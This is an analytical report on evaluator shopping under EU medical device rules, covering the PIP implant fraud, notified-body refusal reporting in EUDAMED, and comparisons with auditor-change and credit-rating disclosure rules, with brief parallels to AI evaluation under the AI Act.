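The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) caused the best-known scandal of the period. In 2010 French regulators discovered that it had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. According to the Commission, PIP had apparently done so for several years, harming thousands of women around the world. The company went bankrupt and the police arrested its founder.

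Because the manufacturer, PIP, was insolvent, some of the women sought compensation from its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) describes the case of a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000, plus any future damages, from TÜV, which had been PIP's notified body from 1998 to 2008. She argued that if TÜV had examined PIP's books more closely, it would have found that PIP was buying industrial silicone.

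Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients, so TÜV could not be liable to them. The patient appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what the directive required.

In February 2017, the European court held that notified bodies existed to protect the people who end up using the devices, but had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices themselves or go through the manufacturer's business records. A notified body had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations only when there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to decide when a body that failed to do so had to pay damages.

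French courts had meanwhile issued contradictory rulings. A lower court ordered TÜV to compensate women in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015 and told the women to pay the money back, and in January 2017 the lower court again found TÜV liable. TÜV said it would appeal.

TÜV may have had reason to suspect PIP. *Neither protective nor harmonized* (Jarman, Rozenblum and Huang, 2020) cites a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent to PIP in June 2000, two years after TÜV began working for the company. The letter alone doesn't show what TÜV knew or whether PIP had already switched to industrial silicone.

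### Was PIP a case of shopping?

The PIP case is poor evidence of evaluator shopping. PIP chose a notified body in another country, as the system allowed, but TÜV, a large German certifier, is not an obvious choice for a company seeking weak supervision. None of the accounts of the litigation or the Commission's response describes an earlier refusal by another body, or suggests that PIP chose TÜV because it was lenient. PIP also deceived TÜV by selling something other than what it had approved, so even the strictest body in Europe could have approved the same file. Miller's committee, which was very critical of the system, also regarded the case as deliberate fraud.

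The scandal did expose weak inspection. A notified body can easily miss this kind of fraud if it announces its visits and looks only at what the manufacturer shows it. Compulsory reporting of refusals would not have helped, because there was apparently no refusal to report. An AI developer could cause the same problem by having an evaluator test one version of a model and then releasing another.

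The court's ruling is still of some relevance to shopping. If unannounced inspections were not a general duty, each notified body could decide whether to make them, and the Commission had found that bodies decided differently. A body that inspected without warning risked losing clients to one that did not. The threat of being sued did little to offset this pressure, because any penalty for a lax inspection was distant and uncertain. Seven years after the fraud came to light, the courts had still not settled whether TÜV was liable.

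### The clean-up

In 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed on a plan for immediate action under the existing directives. In early 2013 they began sending joint teams of auditors from several countries and the Commission to inspect notified bodies.

EUbusiness' *Improving the safety of medical devices* (2013) describes two further measures that the Commission adopted in September 2013. The first was a regulation requiring experts from the Commission and other member states to take part in assessing a notified body before a country could designate it. The country then had to keep monitoring the body and withdraw its designation if it no longer met the requirements. The second was a recommendation on how notified bodies should do their work. Under the new measures, they had to make random unannounced visits to factories and check samples from production, or face suspension or loss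 of designation. Where a manufacturer might substitute a raw material, as PIP had, the body also had to check that the amount bought matched the number of finished products.

Requiring every notified body to make unannounced visits addressed one way of competing on leniency, because manufacturers had less to gain from looking for a body that never made them.

By late September 2013, the joint audit teams had completed 11 audits and planned eight more that year. Two notified bodies had been forced to stop issuing certificates until they corrected their deficiencies. The following month, Maxwell (2013) reported in *Notified bodies dropping like flies* that at least five of the 12 bodies audited so far had received some kind of sanction.

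That proportion is striking, and it comes from official inspections rather than conversations with sales staff. We can't apply it to all 78 bodies, though, because the authorities may have started with those they already suspected. A sanction also doesn't prove that a body was courting clients, since its assessments might have been weak only because it had too few qualified staff.

Other bodies chose to leave the market. *Intensified surveillance of medical devices*, from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, reports that the tougher requirements led some bodies in Switzerland and elsewhere in Europe to stop certifying devices. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that the number of bodies working under the main device directive fell by almost a quarter over several years, from 75 to 58, and attributes the fall to the scrutiny that followed the fake hip. These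 totals don't separate bodies that lost their designation from those that left voluntarily, and they don't show whether any remaining bodies were restricted to assessing fewer kinds of device.

These closures forced some manufacturers to switch bodies. When a body gave up its designation, its certificates became invalid once the designation expired, and a manufacturer needed another body to put more of those products on the market. Swissmedic told companies to allow several months for the change. Anyone searching the records for signs of shopping would therefore have to exclude a large number of forced switches.

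Manufacturers could still choose freely among the remaining bodies. Jarman and colleagues, who studied EU and national policy documents, concluded in 2020 that the revised law had not fixed the EU's underlying problems of a fragmented market and poor patient safety. They expected little to change without strong and consistent support for putting the new rules into practice. Their analysis supports the view that the system gave manufacturers opportunities to shop for lenient bodies, but policy documents can't show how many did so.

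### Did manufacturers switch after a refusal?

Evidence that manufacturers shopped for lenient notified bodies is thin. One of the clearest warnings came from John Howlett of BSI, the British standards organisation, which is itself a notified body. EAHP's *European CE system for devices called in to question*, a report by Europe's hospital pharmacists, says he told the parliamentary inquiry that a manufacturer whose device failed with one body could keep trying in other countries until it got a certificate. Howlett was well placed to know, since BSI could have seen products it had turned down reappear with another body's certificate, but he also had a commercial reason to complain about lenient rivals. In the report, he describes what manufacturers could do but doesn't name one that had done it.

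UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012), which announced the MPs' findings, warned that manufacturers were seeking approval in the countries with the least stringent regimes, a practice the committee called "forum shopping". The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *MPs slam medical body over hip implant scandal* summarises the committee's report as saying that some manufacturers took an implant that one body had rejected to another body and got it approved. Neither account names a device or manufacturer, or gives the number of cases. Four months later Miller told the Commons that "we simply do not know how widespread the problem is".

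They did not know because the information was confidential. The directives had some rules on passing refusals to authorities and other notified bodies, but the public could not see the refusals, and Miller called it ridiculous that an earlier rejection counted as commercially confidential. Cohen (2012), in *Deborah Cohen reports from the Parliamentary Select Committee*, complained that the MHRA did not even know which implants doctors were using. To find out how often manufacturers switched after a refusal, a researcher would have needed a list of refused applications, the certificates that other bodies later issued for the same devices, and a way to tell whether the manufacturer had fixed the fault in between.

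Switching after a refusal may also have been rare because manufacturers went to a lenient body first and were never refused. The Hungarian body's boast, if true, fits this explanation. But a low failure rate does not necessarily show leniency, because a careful notified body may let manufacturers correct deficiencies before it decides.

Official audits, the Commission's own findings and the undercover reporters' work provide strong evidence that some notified bodies fell short. There is reasonable evidence that some bodies competed by promising an easy assessment, but it rests heavily on a single investigation and on what staff said to people they took for customers. The only evidence that manufacturers switched bodies after a refusal is general testimony.

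The MPs wanted a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to a notified body, so that such switching would be visible. Miller also proposed that, even without EU legislation, the National Health Service could require any company bidding to supply an implant to disclose its full regulatory history, including any assessments it had failed.

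## What must be reported when a notified body refuses a device?

A notified body that refuses to certify a device must now record the refusal in EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, where anyone can look it up. If the manufacturer withdraws its application first, the body must still make a record, but the public can't see it. If the body talks the manufacturer out of applying, it doesn't have to record anything. In all three cases the manufacturer may take the device to another notified body, which may certify it. These gaps also matter for AI, because the EU's AI Act has similar articles.

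### The old directives

Under the device directives, a manufacturer applying to a notified body had to declare in writing that it had not submitted the same application to another body. This made it harder to apply to several bodies at once and keep the best result, but manufacturers did not have to say how earlier applications had ended.

Notified bodies were supposed to supply that information. The directives, as amended in 2007, required a body that refused a certificate to tell its national authority and the other notified bodies, but the public was not told. *Designation and Monitoring of Notified Bodies* (2001), a set of non-binding European Commission guidelines, called for bodies to share what they learned about a client only with that client and the authorities. The few exceptions included reporting refusals to other notified bodies and releasing information about devices that had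 proved dangerous in normal use.

Notified bodies should therefore have known about one another's refusals even in the years when British MPs complained that the information was secret. A strict body could use a refusal notice to decide what to examine more closely, but a lenient body could ignore the notice without outsiders knowing.

The duty applied to refused certificates, so a manufacturer that withdrew its application before the decision left nothing to report.

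### The duties in the MDR

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the MDR, lets a manufacturer choose any notified body designated for its type of device. But under Article 53, the manufacturer may not apply to a second body in parallel for the same conformity assessment procedure. If the manufacturer withdraws an application before the body decides, the body must inform the other notified bodies through EUDAMED. When the manufacturer then applies elsewhere, it must declare the withdrawal and provide information about any earlier application that another body refused.

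Under Article 53, a manufacturer must "provide information" about a refusal, but it only has to declare whether it has withdrawn an application and need not say why. The new body can ask for the reason, because the same article lets it require any information it needs to do the assessment properly.

Manufacturers must disclose a refusal only if it was for "the same conformity assessment", which Article 53 doesn't define. If a manufacturer alters an implant after a refusal, it may be unclear whether the altered implant is the same device with a fault repaired or a different device. Manufacturers of class III devices can also choose between two procedures. In one, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. In the other, it tests a specimen of the device and then checks that production matches it. A manufacturer refused under one procedure might argue that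 it need not disclose the refusal when applying under the other.

The MDR also distinguishes between refusing an application and refusing a certificate. The notified body first decides whether to accept the application. Annex VII of the European Union regulation requires it to check that the application is complete, that the product is a medical device in the right risk class, and that the manufacturer has chosen a suitable procedure. The body must also check that it has the designation and the staff to do the work. If it turns the manufacturer away at this point, it has refused an application without judging whether the device is safe. If it accepts the application, it audits the manufacturer and assesses the technical documentation, then issues or refuses a certificate.

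Article 56 requires public access to information about refused certificates. Annex VII makes refused and withdrawn applications accessible only to other notified bodies, and Article 57 extends that access to national authorities and the Commission.

There is a good case for keeping refused applications private, because a notified body may refuse one merely because it is short of staff, and publishing that refusal could damage the manufacturer's reputation. The case is weaker for withdrawals, because a manufacturer can withdraw at any time before the final decision, even after the assessors have found serious faults, and the public won't see the record.

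Article 58 covers manufacturers that change notified bodies voluntarily. The manufacturer, the new body and, "where practicable", the old body must sign an agreement. The agreement must state when the old certificates become invalid, the last batch for which the old body is responsible, and how documents will pass between the two bodies. It doesn't have to include the manufacturer's reason for leaving or any objections the old body had raised. A manufacturer could therefore leave a body that was raising objections before that body suspended a certificate. The old body would then withdraw its certificates and could record the reason in EUDAMED as a transfer to another notified body.

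### What EUDAMED records

Notified bodies make all of these entries themselves and had to begin doing so in May 2026, according to BSI's *European database on Medical Devices* (2026). The European Commission's *EUDAMED Enumerations* (2024) lists the database's menu options, including a separate option for each of the three ways an application can fail.

| Entry | Who ended the process, and when | Reasons on the menu | Who can see it |
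|---|---|---|---|
| Refused application | The notified body, before assessing the device | Incomplete application; wrong classification or procedure; outside the body's designation; too few resources; other | Authorities, the Commission and other notified bodies |
| Withdrawn application | The manufacturer, at any time before the decision | None written for withdrawals | Authorities, the Commission and other notified bodies |
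| Refused certificate | The notified body, after the assessment | Faults not corrected; quality management failure; product quality issues; legal requirements not met; manufacturer out of business; breach of contract; other | Everyone, apart from comments and documents |

A refused certificate doesn't always mean the device was unsafe, because the manufacturer may have gone out of business or broken its contract with the notified body.

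The European Commission's *EUDAMED Business Rules* (2024) requires a notified body that refuses a certificate to enter its own identity, the manufacturer, the type of certificate, the devices concerned, and the date and reason for the refusal. The body identifies the manufacturer by a registration number, so a search should find earlier refusals even if the company has changed its name, but probably not refusals of a sister company with its own number.

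The public can see the reason the notified body picked from the menu, but not its comments or the document setting out its decision. Under the 2024 rules, only the body that made the decision, the Commission and national authorities can see the comments and the document. Other notified bodies can't, although they are most likely to receive the manufacturer's next application. A body might learn from EUDAMED that a competitor refused an implant because of "product quality issues", but it would have to ask the manufacturer what the issues were.

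A notified body can't edit or delete a registered entry. It can only mark the entry as discarded, which is meant for correcting errors. The public can no longer see a discarded certificate record, but the authorities can, so a body that discarded a refusal as a favour to a client would risk discovery.

The European Commission's *EUDAMED release notes* (2026) indicate that the public site's certificate search includes refused certificates. Refused and withdrawn applications have a separate search page, and the Commission's *EUDAMED user guide* (2024) explains how the national authorities that supervise notified bodies can use it. That page does not cover applications still in progress, so a notified body has to rely largely on the manufacturer's word about whether another body is already assessing the same device.

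Authorities get more information about the riskiest devices. Before a notified body certifies a new class III implant, it generally has to send its assessment of the clinical evidence to an expert panel appointed by the European Commission. National authorities receive the assessment too. If the body later refuses the certificate or the manufacturer withdraws, EUDAMED automatically links that outcome to the record of the consultation, according to a Commission guide.

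### Refused by body A, then taken to body B

Suppose a manufacturer asks notified body A to certify a new hip implant, a class III device. Body A accepts the application and assesses the implant, but finds that it releases too much metal into the patient. The manufacturer fails to correct the fault. Staff who took no part in the assessment review the file, as the MDR requires, and body A refuses the certificate.

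Body A enters the refusal in EUDAMED, where the public can see it. If the manufacturer then applies to body B, it has to provide information about the refusal. If it conceals the refusal, body B can find it in the database. Body B may well ask about it before the application. Team-NB's *MDR Certification Process (including Pre-application, Application and Post Application phases)* (2026) lists details of previous applications, including those that never reached a final assessment, among the information a manufacturer should supply before it gets a quotation.

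Body B must carry out its own assessment. Annex VII requires it to base its decision on its assessment documents and "additional information available", which should include the earlier refusal. But that refusal doesn't bind body B, which may certify the implant if it is satisfied that the implant meets the legal requirements. The articles on refusals don't require body B to contact body A, obtain its report or explain why their conclusions differ.

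It makes sense to allow this, since body A may have made a mistake or the manufacturer may have fixed the implant. But how useful the disclosure is then depends mainly on body B, which the manufacturer chose. A strict body would ask for body A's report and check that the manufacturer had dealt with each fault, while a lenient one could accept the manufacturer's explanation and continue.

If body B issues a certificate, anyone can find both decisions in EUDAMED, but they have to match them by manufacturer and device because each notified body gives applications its own reference numbers. This is easy if both entries use the same Basic UDI-DI, the code that identifies a device model. It is harder if body A identified the implant only by name, or refused a certificate covering a whole group of devices.

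Someone who finds both entries still won't know whether the manufacturer fixed the implant between the two assessments, because the public record gives only the date of the refusal and a broad reason for it.

If body A had instead refused the *application*, for example because it had no staff free to assess hip implants, the public would not see the refusal and body B would have little reason to worry.

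### Withdrawn the day before the decision

Suppose the manufacturer withdraws its application the day before body A is due to decide. It may already know what the decision will be. Under Annex VII, the assessors must write a report that includes a recommendation, and the body must give this report to the manufacturer. Other staff then review the file and make the final decision. If the manufacturer receives the report before then, it can read a recommendation to refuse and withdraw before the decision is made.

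Body A has then not refused anything, so it makes no public entry, but it must still record the withdrawal. Team-NB mentions this duty only when describing the application review, when the body decides whether to take the job. But Article 53 applies to any withdrawal before the decision on the conformity assessment, so even a withdrawal on the last day before that decision must be recorded.

Body B can find the record and must receive the manufacturer's declaration, but neither has to include an explanation of what went wrong. A known fault listed in the European Commission's release notes shows that the database form has a field for reasons, but the 2024 menu contains only reasons a notified body might refuse an application. Body A could choose "other" and add a comment, but it could attach a document only if it had refused the application. A manufacturer that withdrew because it ran out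 of money might therefore leave much the same record as one that withdrew after reading a damning report.

To learn more, body B has to use its power to demand information from the manufacturer. A careful body would ask for body A's report, but if body B doesn't, it can certify the implant without knowing what body A found. National authorities should have body A's clinical assessment from the consultation with the expert panel, but they don't approve each certificate before a notified body issues it. Surgeons and patients would see only body B's certificate.

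A manufacturer that expects a refusal therefore has an incentive to withdraw its application. It has to pay for a new assessment and wait for the result either way, but withdrawing keeps the failure off the public record.

A manufacturer may be able to avoid a refusal less visibly by dropping one doubtful device from an application that covers several. Team-NB tells manufacturers to discuss any changes to a submitted application with the notified body, but its guidance leaves open whether removing a device counts as a withdrawal that the body must report.

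### Discouraged before applying

A manufacturer usually contacts a notified body by phone, email or web form before it applies. The body checks that the product is a medical device and that the manufacturer has put it in the right risk class, and then quotes a price. Suppose during these discussions an employee of body A looks at the evidence for the hip implant and tells the manufacturer not to apply, because it would probably fail with this data.

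The MDR requires notified bodies to have documented procedures for the pre-application stage, but they only have to notify EUDAMED of applications. If a manufacturer talks to a notified body and never applies, EUDAMED has no record of it. The manufacturer doesn't have to tell a second notified body about the conversation either. If the second body asks about previous applications, the manufacturer can truthfully answer that there were none.

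The ban on parallel applications doesn't apply at this stage. A manufacturer could request quotations from all 51 notified bodies that the European Commission counted under the MDR in December 2025, and choose the one that seemed easiest to satisfy. The reporters with the fake hip did much the same in 2012. If they repeated their investigation today and stopped before a formal application, EUDAMED would have no record of it.

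Informal advice is often useful because it can save a manufacturer from paying for an assessment it is bound to fail. The body that gives the warning is probably a strict one, and a duty to report every such conversation might make its staff less frank. But without any record, authorities can't tell whether a manufacturer chose a notified body for its expertise or because several others had advised it not to apply to them.

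The Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the MDR would leave the reporting duties in Article 53 unchanged and keep refused certificates in EUDAMED. It would also give notified bodies a legal basis for "structured dialogue" with manufacturers before and after they apply. Bodies would have to follow documented procedures for these discussions, which might give authorities more to inspect. But manufacturers could learn more about a body's likely verdict before making an application that could lead to a recorded refusal.

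Another proposed change would have national authorities act as ombudsmen in disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies. A manufacturer that thought one body had treated it unfairly could then complain instead of looking for another. None of these changes is law yet. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) reports that national governments broadly welcomed the proposal but were still negotiating it in June.

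## Has refusal reporting worked for medical devices?

It is too early to tell. Notified bodies have had to enter refusals in EUDAMED only since 28 May 2026, nine years after the EU adopted the MDR. The available figures come from earlier surveys, which mix faults in devices with mistakes in paperwork. There is better evidence that notified bodies still differ from one another, so manufacturers may gain by choosing carefully among them.

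### Why the database came late

In 2017 the EU expected the EUDAMED database to become complete and compulsory between 2022 and 2024, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745* (2025). The Commission took longer than planned to build the database's six modules, and under the original law none could become compulsory until all six worked. In 2024 the EU changed the law so that each module could become compulsory once it was finished.

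The Commission opened the company registration module for voluntary use in 2020, and the device and certificate modules in 2021. It set 28 May 2026 as the date when these three and the market surveillance module would become compulsory. The module for reporting serious incidents was to follow, and the one for clinical studies was still under development in late 2025. Refusals are recorded in the certificate module, so the May date applies to them too.

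The MDR kept the old directives' rules on sharing information about certificates in force until the database worked, so notified bodies had to tell one another about refused certificates but not about withdrawn applications. Manufacturers have had to declare earlier refusals and withdrawals since May 2021, and this duty did not depend on the database. For five years, notified bodies therefore had to rely largely on manufacturers' honesty to learn about withdrawals.

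### What the surveys count

The Commission pays for a regular survey of notified bodies. The latest results, in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), cover all 52 bodies designated under the MDR. Between their designation and 28 February 2026, these bodies received 31,902 applications, refused 989 and issued about 18,000 certificates.

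That is a refusal rate of about 3 per cent. The applications include many that are still pending and more than 9,700 requests to change existing certificates. Without the change requests, the rate would be a little over 4 per cent, assuming none of the refusals concerned them.

The bodies gave these reasons for refusing applications:

| Reason | Times given | Share of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the body's designation | 156 | 30% |
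| Incomplete application | 131 | 25% |
| Other | 109 | 21% |
| Wrong qualification or classification of the product | 85 | 16% |
| Too few resources at the notified body | 30 | 6% |
| Wrong assessment procedure | 13 | 2% |

These add up to only 524 reasons for 989 refusals. Since one refusal can have several reasons, at least 465 refusals, or nearly half, are missing from the breakdown.

The count of refusals is also unstable. It is a running total, so it should never fall, but it dropped from 1,157 in August 2025 to 918 in October because notified bodies changed how they counted them.

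Refusal figures are hard to compare across years. *Notified Body Survey on Certificates and Applications under the Medical Devices/IVD Regulation* reports that in July 2023, 47 per cent of refusals were for work outside the body's scope and 27 per cent were for incomplete files. The out-of-scope share has since fallen to 30 per cent, perhaps because manufacturers have learned which bodies can assess which devices. But the European Commission's evaluation, which used a different survey, puts the share at 55 per cent (631 of 1,149 refusals), so the fall may only reflect a change in counting.

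### Why the reason for a refusal matters

If a notified body isn't designated to assess heart valves, its refusal of a heart valve is no evidence that the valve is dangerous. Suppose 50 of the 989 refusals were due to a fault in the device. Anyone who treated every refusal as a safety warning would be wrong about 19 times out of 20, and would probably soon start ignoring them.

EUDAMED addresses part of this problem by recording refused applications and refused certificates separately, along with a reason. The survey doesn't separate the two, so it gives no number for refused certificates, the only kind of failure the public can look up. Its "other" category combines unresolved faults and unmet requirements, which could matter greatly for safety, with language differences and customer withdrawals. The refusals most relevant to evaluator shopping may therefore be in the least informative category.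 The same could happen in EUDAMED, whose menus also have an "other" option.

Some refusals that look administrative, such as those over a device's risk class, deserve a closer look. A manufacturer that disagrees with one body about the class has a reason to look for another that will accept a lower one, and so a lighter assessment. But the manufacturer is sometimes right. The European Commission counted 23 national decisions on classification disputes under the MDR, some favoring the manufacturer and others the body.

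Even a register that gave a clear reason for every refusal would miss most of the problems that assessors find. In the February survey, only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In an earlier survey, 71 per cent of bodies said that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Bodies refuse only about 3 per cent of applications, so they probably resolve most problems by asking for more information. That is reasonable, but it means that a strict body and a lenient one may differ mainly in how many questions they ask and which answers they accept, even if neither refuses any applications.

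### What else changed under the MDR

Suppose manufacturers do shop less than they did under the directives. Refusal reporting would be only one of several possible explanations.

The MDR made it harder to become a notified body by requiring all the bodies to apply for a new designation and meet stricter requirements for staff and procedures. The process has taken 1,041 days on average, although the latest bodies to finish needed 745. By July 2023, only 38 bodies had been designated under the MDR, compared with 58 under the main device directive after the scandals. Of the 51 designated by October 2025, only six were newcomers. Some lenient bodies may simply never have regained a designation.

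The shortage also created queues. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates. A body with more work than its staff can handle can choose which clients to accept, and has little reason to attract them by promising an easy assessment. The queues could therefore have reduced catering to clients even if disclosure had no effect.

Long waits discourage switching as well. About half the bodies that have issued certificates covering both a quality management system and a product typically take 13 to 18 months to do so, and most of the others take longer. A manufacturer that has just been refused faces another wait of that length if it switches, whether or not anyone knows about the refusal. But the delay also gives manufacturers more reason to choose a lenient body the first time.

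The shortage has since eased. In the previous round of the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, with data to the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 notified bodies were taking new clients. The European Commission found that companies and others it consulted no longer saw capacity as a main problem for medical devices, though the Commission was less sure about diagnostic tests. However, Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, still blames backlogs on a shortage of notified bodies.

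Demand is likely to stay high for a while, because many older devices can remain on sale without an MDR certificate until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. At the end of 2025, 22 of the 52 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished moving their devices to the new system. Once that work runs out, bodies may have to compete harder for clients. That will be a better test of refusal reporting than the current period, when they have plenty of business.

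### Has anyone measured the effect?

The European Commission's evaluation does not isolate the effect of refusal reporting. It covers 2017 to 2024, when entering refusals in EUDAMED was still voluntary. The Commission also decided that it could not estimate what would have happened without the MDR, because the older data were too inconsistent and too much time had passed between the law's design and its application. The pandemic had disrupted the industry during that time.

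No study could yet measure what compulsory entries have achieved, because they began about six months ago and a single assessment often takes more than twice that long.

An early sign that manufacturers are trying to stay off the public record would be a rise in withdrawn applications relative to refused certificates. The Commission and national authorities could look for this in EUDAMED, although they lack a complete record of withdrawals from before May 2026 to compare with. Outside researchers can't look for it because withdrawals aren't public.

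### Notified bodies still differ

The MDR was supposed to make notified bodies more alike. The European Commission concluded that it had not yet done so, partly because the bodies interpreted the requirements differently and national authorities supervised them differently. Each authority monitors the bodies in its own country, without direct central oversight. More manufacturers and other companies disagreed than agreed that assessments had become more uniform than under the directives.

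Much of this evidence is the opinion of people who chose to respond to a consultation and may have been unhappier than average. It also doesn't show which bodies are lenient. The Commission says the differences cause unpredictability and unfair competition, but does not accuse manufacturers of exploiting them. Still, large differences between assessors make shopping around worthwhile, and they remained after five years under the new rules.

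In December 2025, the Commission proposed closer supervision to reduce these differences (COM(2025) 1023). The joint teams that assess bodies before designation would also help monitor them afterwards, at least every two years, and this monitoring would replace the full reassessment every five years. It would address leniency more directly than refusal reporting does, because inspectors could examine the files of devices that a body had passed.

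Other parts of the proposal could weaken the checks on leniency. Notified bodies would carry out unannounced audits only "for cause", which would partly undo the response to the PIP scandal. If bodies could decide what counted as a cause, a manufacturer could again look for a body that seldom found one. Bodies would also examine fewer technical files for medium-risk devices. Certificates would normally have no expiry date, and periodic reviews would replace renewals. That would save work but give bodies fewer occasions to refuse a certificate.

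The European Commission would also gain the power to set notified bodies' fees. It wants to make fees more predictable and prevent excessive charges. Fixed fees would stop bodies from undercutting one another, as some did when quoting for the fake hip, but bodies could still compete on leniency, as the New York garages did. If the Commission fixes fees, the joint inspections will have to be good enough to catch lenient bodies.

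The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position on the proposal on 8 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) said in late November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text.

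### Are delay and cost the bigger problem?

Gemmell, who heads regulatory affairs at the Scottish organisation InnoScot Health, says companies face slow assessments, unpredictable delays and high compliance costs, and argues that patients lose access to useful devices as a result. The European Commission largely accepts this. It found that manufacturers had withdrawn some products, especially low-earning devices for small groups of patients, and it estimates that its reforms would save more than €3 billion a year. Small and medium-sized companies, which find the costs hardest to bear, make up about 90 per cent of notified bodies' clients.

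Patients can also be harmed when a device never reaches them, so this is a serious objection to making assessments stricter. But notified bodies cause only part of the delay. The European Commission found that manufacturers and notified bodies were responsible for roughly equal shares of the time needed for certification. In the survey at the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 notified bodies said manufacturers had asked to postpone submitting their technical files.

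The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that the Council's version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. It would rather reduce testing and costs as a reward for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Its members earn money from testing, so they have an interest in keeping it compulsory. The TÜV-Verband's alternative would also need safeguards against shopping, because manufacturers would want a body that was quick to recognise their record as good.

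These complaints are mainly about the assessments themselves, and they are a weak argument against reporting refusals. The 989 refusals in the survey average about 19 per notified body since designation. Even if each one required a careful explanation of the assessors' findings, the extra work would be small compared with a certification process that often lasts more than a year.

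## What happened where other industries had to disclose failures or changes of assessor?

No industry offers clear proof that disclosure stops evaluator shopping. American companies must announce every change of auditor, but some still shop for favourable opinions. European credit rating agencies interpreted their disclosure duty so differently that the regulator had to clarify it 12 years after it became law. The American medical regulator considered a similar duty but dropped the idea. The rules for ships are the most promising, because the old assessor must hand its records to the new one, and the owner must complete overdue repairs before getting new certificates. An inquiry has recommended a related duty for building materials in the UK.

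### Company accounts

A listed company needs an auditor's opinion on its accounts every year. A bad opinion, such as a warning that the company may not survive the next 12 months, can frighten off lenders and investors, so the company has a reason to shop for a lenient auditor. It also has the opportunity, because it pays the auditor and can dismiss it.

Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies whenever a company's auditor resigns, is dismissed or declines to stand for reappointment. The company must announce the change on a public form within four business days, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. It must also disclose any disagreements with the auditor during its last two financial years and up to the day the auditor left, according to SEC staff guidance.

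The rule also requires a company to disclose whether, before the switch, it consulted the new auditor about how to account for a transaction or what opinion the auditor might give. PLI, a legal training organisation, reproduces a 2008 filing in which a company that had just hired PwC states that it had no such consultations in the previous two years.

A company that changes auditors must ask the departing auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's announcement of the change, and must publish the letter. US auditing standards also require the new auditor to ask the old one about disagreements and the reasons for the change before taking the job. The new auditor may still accept the client even if the answers are worrying.

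Item 304 requires a company to disclose a change of auditor. But the rule has no effect when an auditor gives in to the threat of dismissal, or when a company picks a lenient auditor from the start.

Comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they switch auditors isn't enough to show whether they shop for lenient auditors, because companies that switch are often in trouble and may get a bad opinion from anyone. In a study of British companies, *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) dealt with this by predicting the opinion each company would get from its existing auditor and from a new one.

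Suppose a struggling company has a 60 per cent chance of a bad audit opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 45 per cent chance if it switches. If it switches and still gets a bad opinion, a before-and-after comparison would show no benefit, even though the switch cut the risk by 15 percentage points. If companies tend to dismiss their auditors when a switch is predicted to lower that risk, they are probably shopping for a lenient auditor.

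Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, when Item 304 was in force. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of the dismissals. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than the others, as we would expect if companies waited until they could guess what the auditor would write.

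The 17 per cent figure depends on predictions of opinions that the other auditor never gave, so it could be some way off. If it is roughly right, about five in six dismissals were for other reasons, and it would usually be wrong to treat a change of auditor as shopping.

Opinion shopping also continued after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditors' independence following the Enron scandal. A study of more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, reported by Compliance Week, found that they could still find a new audit firm less likely to warn of their financial trouble. The study linked opinion shopping to lower audit quality and a greater likelihood of incorrect audit opinions.

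A company may be able to shop for a lenient auditor by switching partners within the same audit firm, which a disclosure duty triggered only by a change of firm would miss. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied Lennox's method to a long run of Spanish data. It found that companies shopped successfully by switching firms, but found no evidence that they did so by switching partners. An earlier study of China had found shopping at partner level too.

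None of these studies compares American companies with and without Item 304, so shopping might have been much more common if companies could have changed auditors quietly. But the studies show that companies will shop even when every switch is public and the old auditor can contradict them.

### Credit ratings in Europe

Testimony and data from the financial crisis left little doubt that banks had shopped for ratings and that agencies had catered to them. The EU responded in 2009 with a law that required each agency to publish a list of the structured finance products, such as CDOs, that banks had submitted to it for an initial review or a preliminary rating, whether or not the bank then hired it. The EU later required agencies to list companies and ordinary debt as well.

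Credit rating agencies disagreed about what they had to disclose. In a letter to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, their association EACRA (2021) said that one dominant agency made the disclosures only when it did not go on to publish a rating. ESMA's *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2022) were meant to end such inconsistencies and applied from July 2022.

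Under ESMA's guidelines, an agency has given a preliminary rating only if it has assessed the creditworthiness of an existing or proposed issuer or debt. It must also have expressed the result in the symbols it uses for public ratings, as Capital Intelligence Ratings' *Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2026) explains, and the result must indicate what public rating the agency would give if the issuer hired it. ESMA wanted to cover both formal and informal contacts, but an analyst who merely remarks that a deal looks weak has probably not given a preliminary rating.

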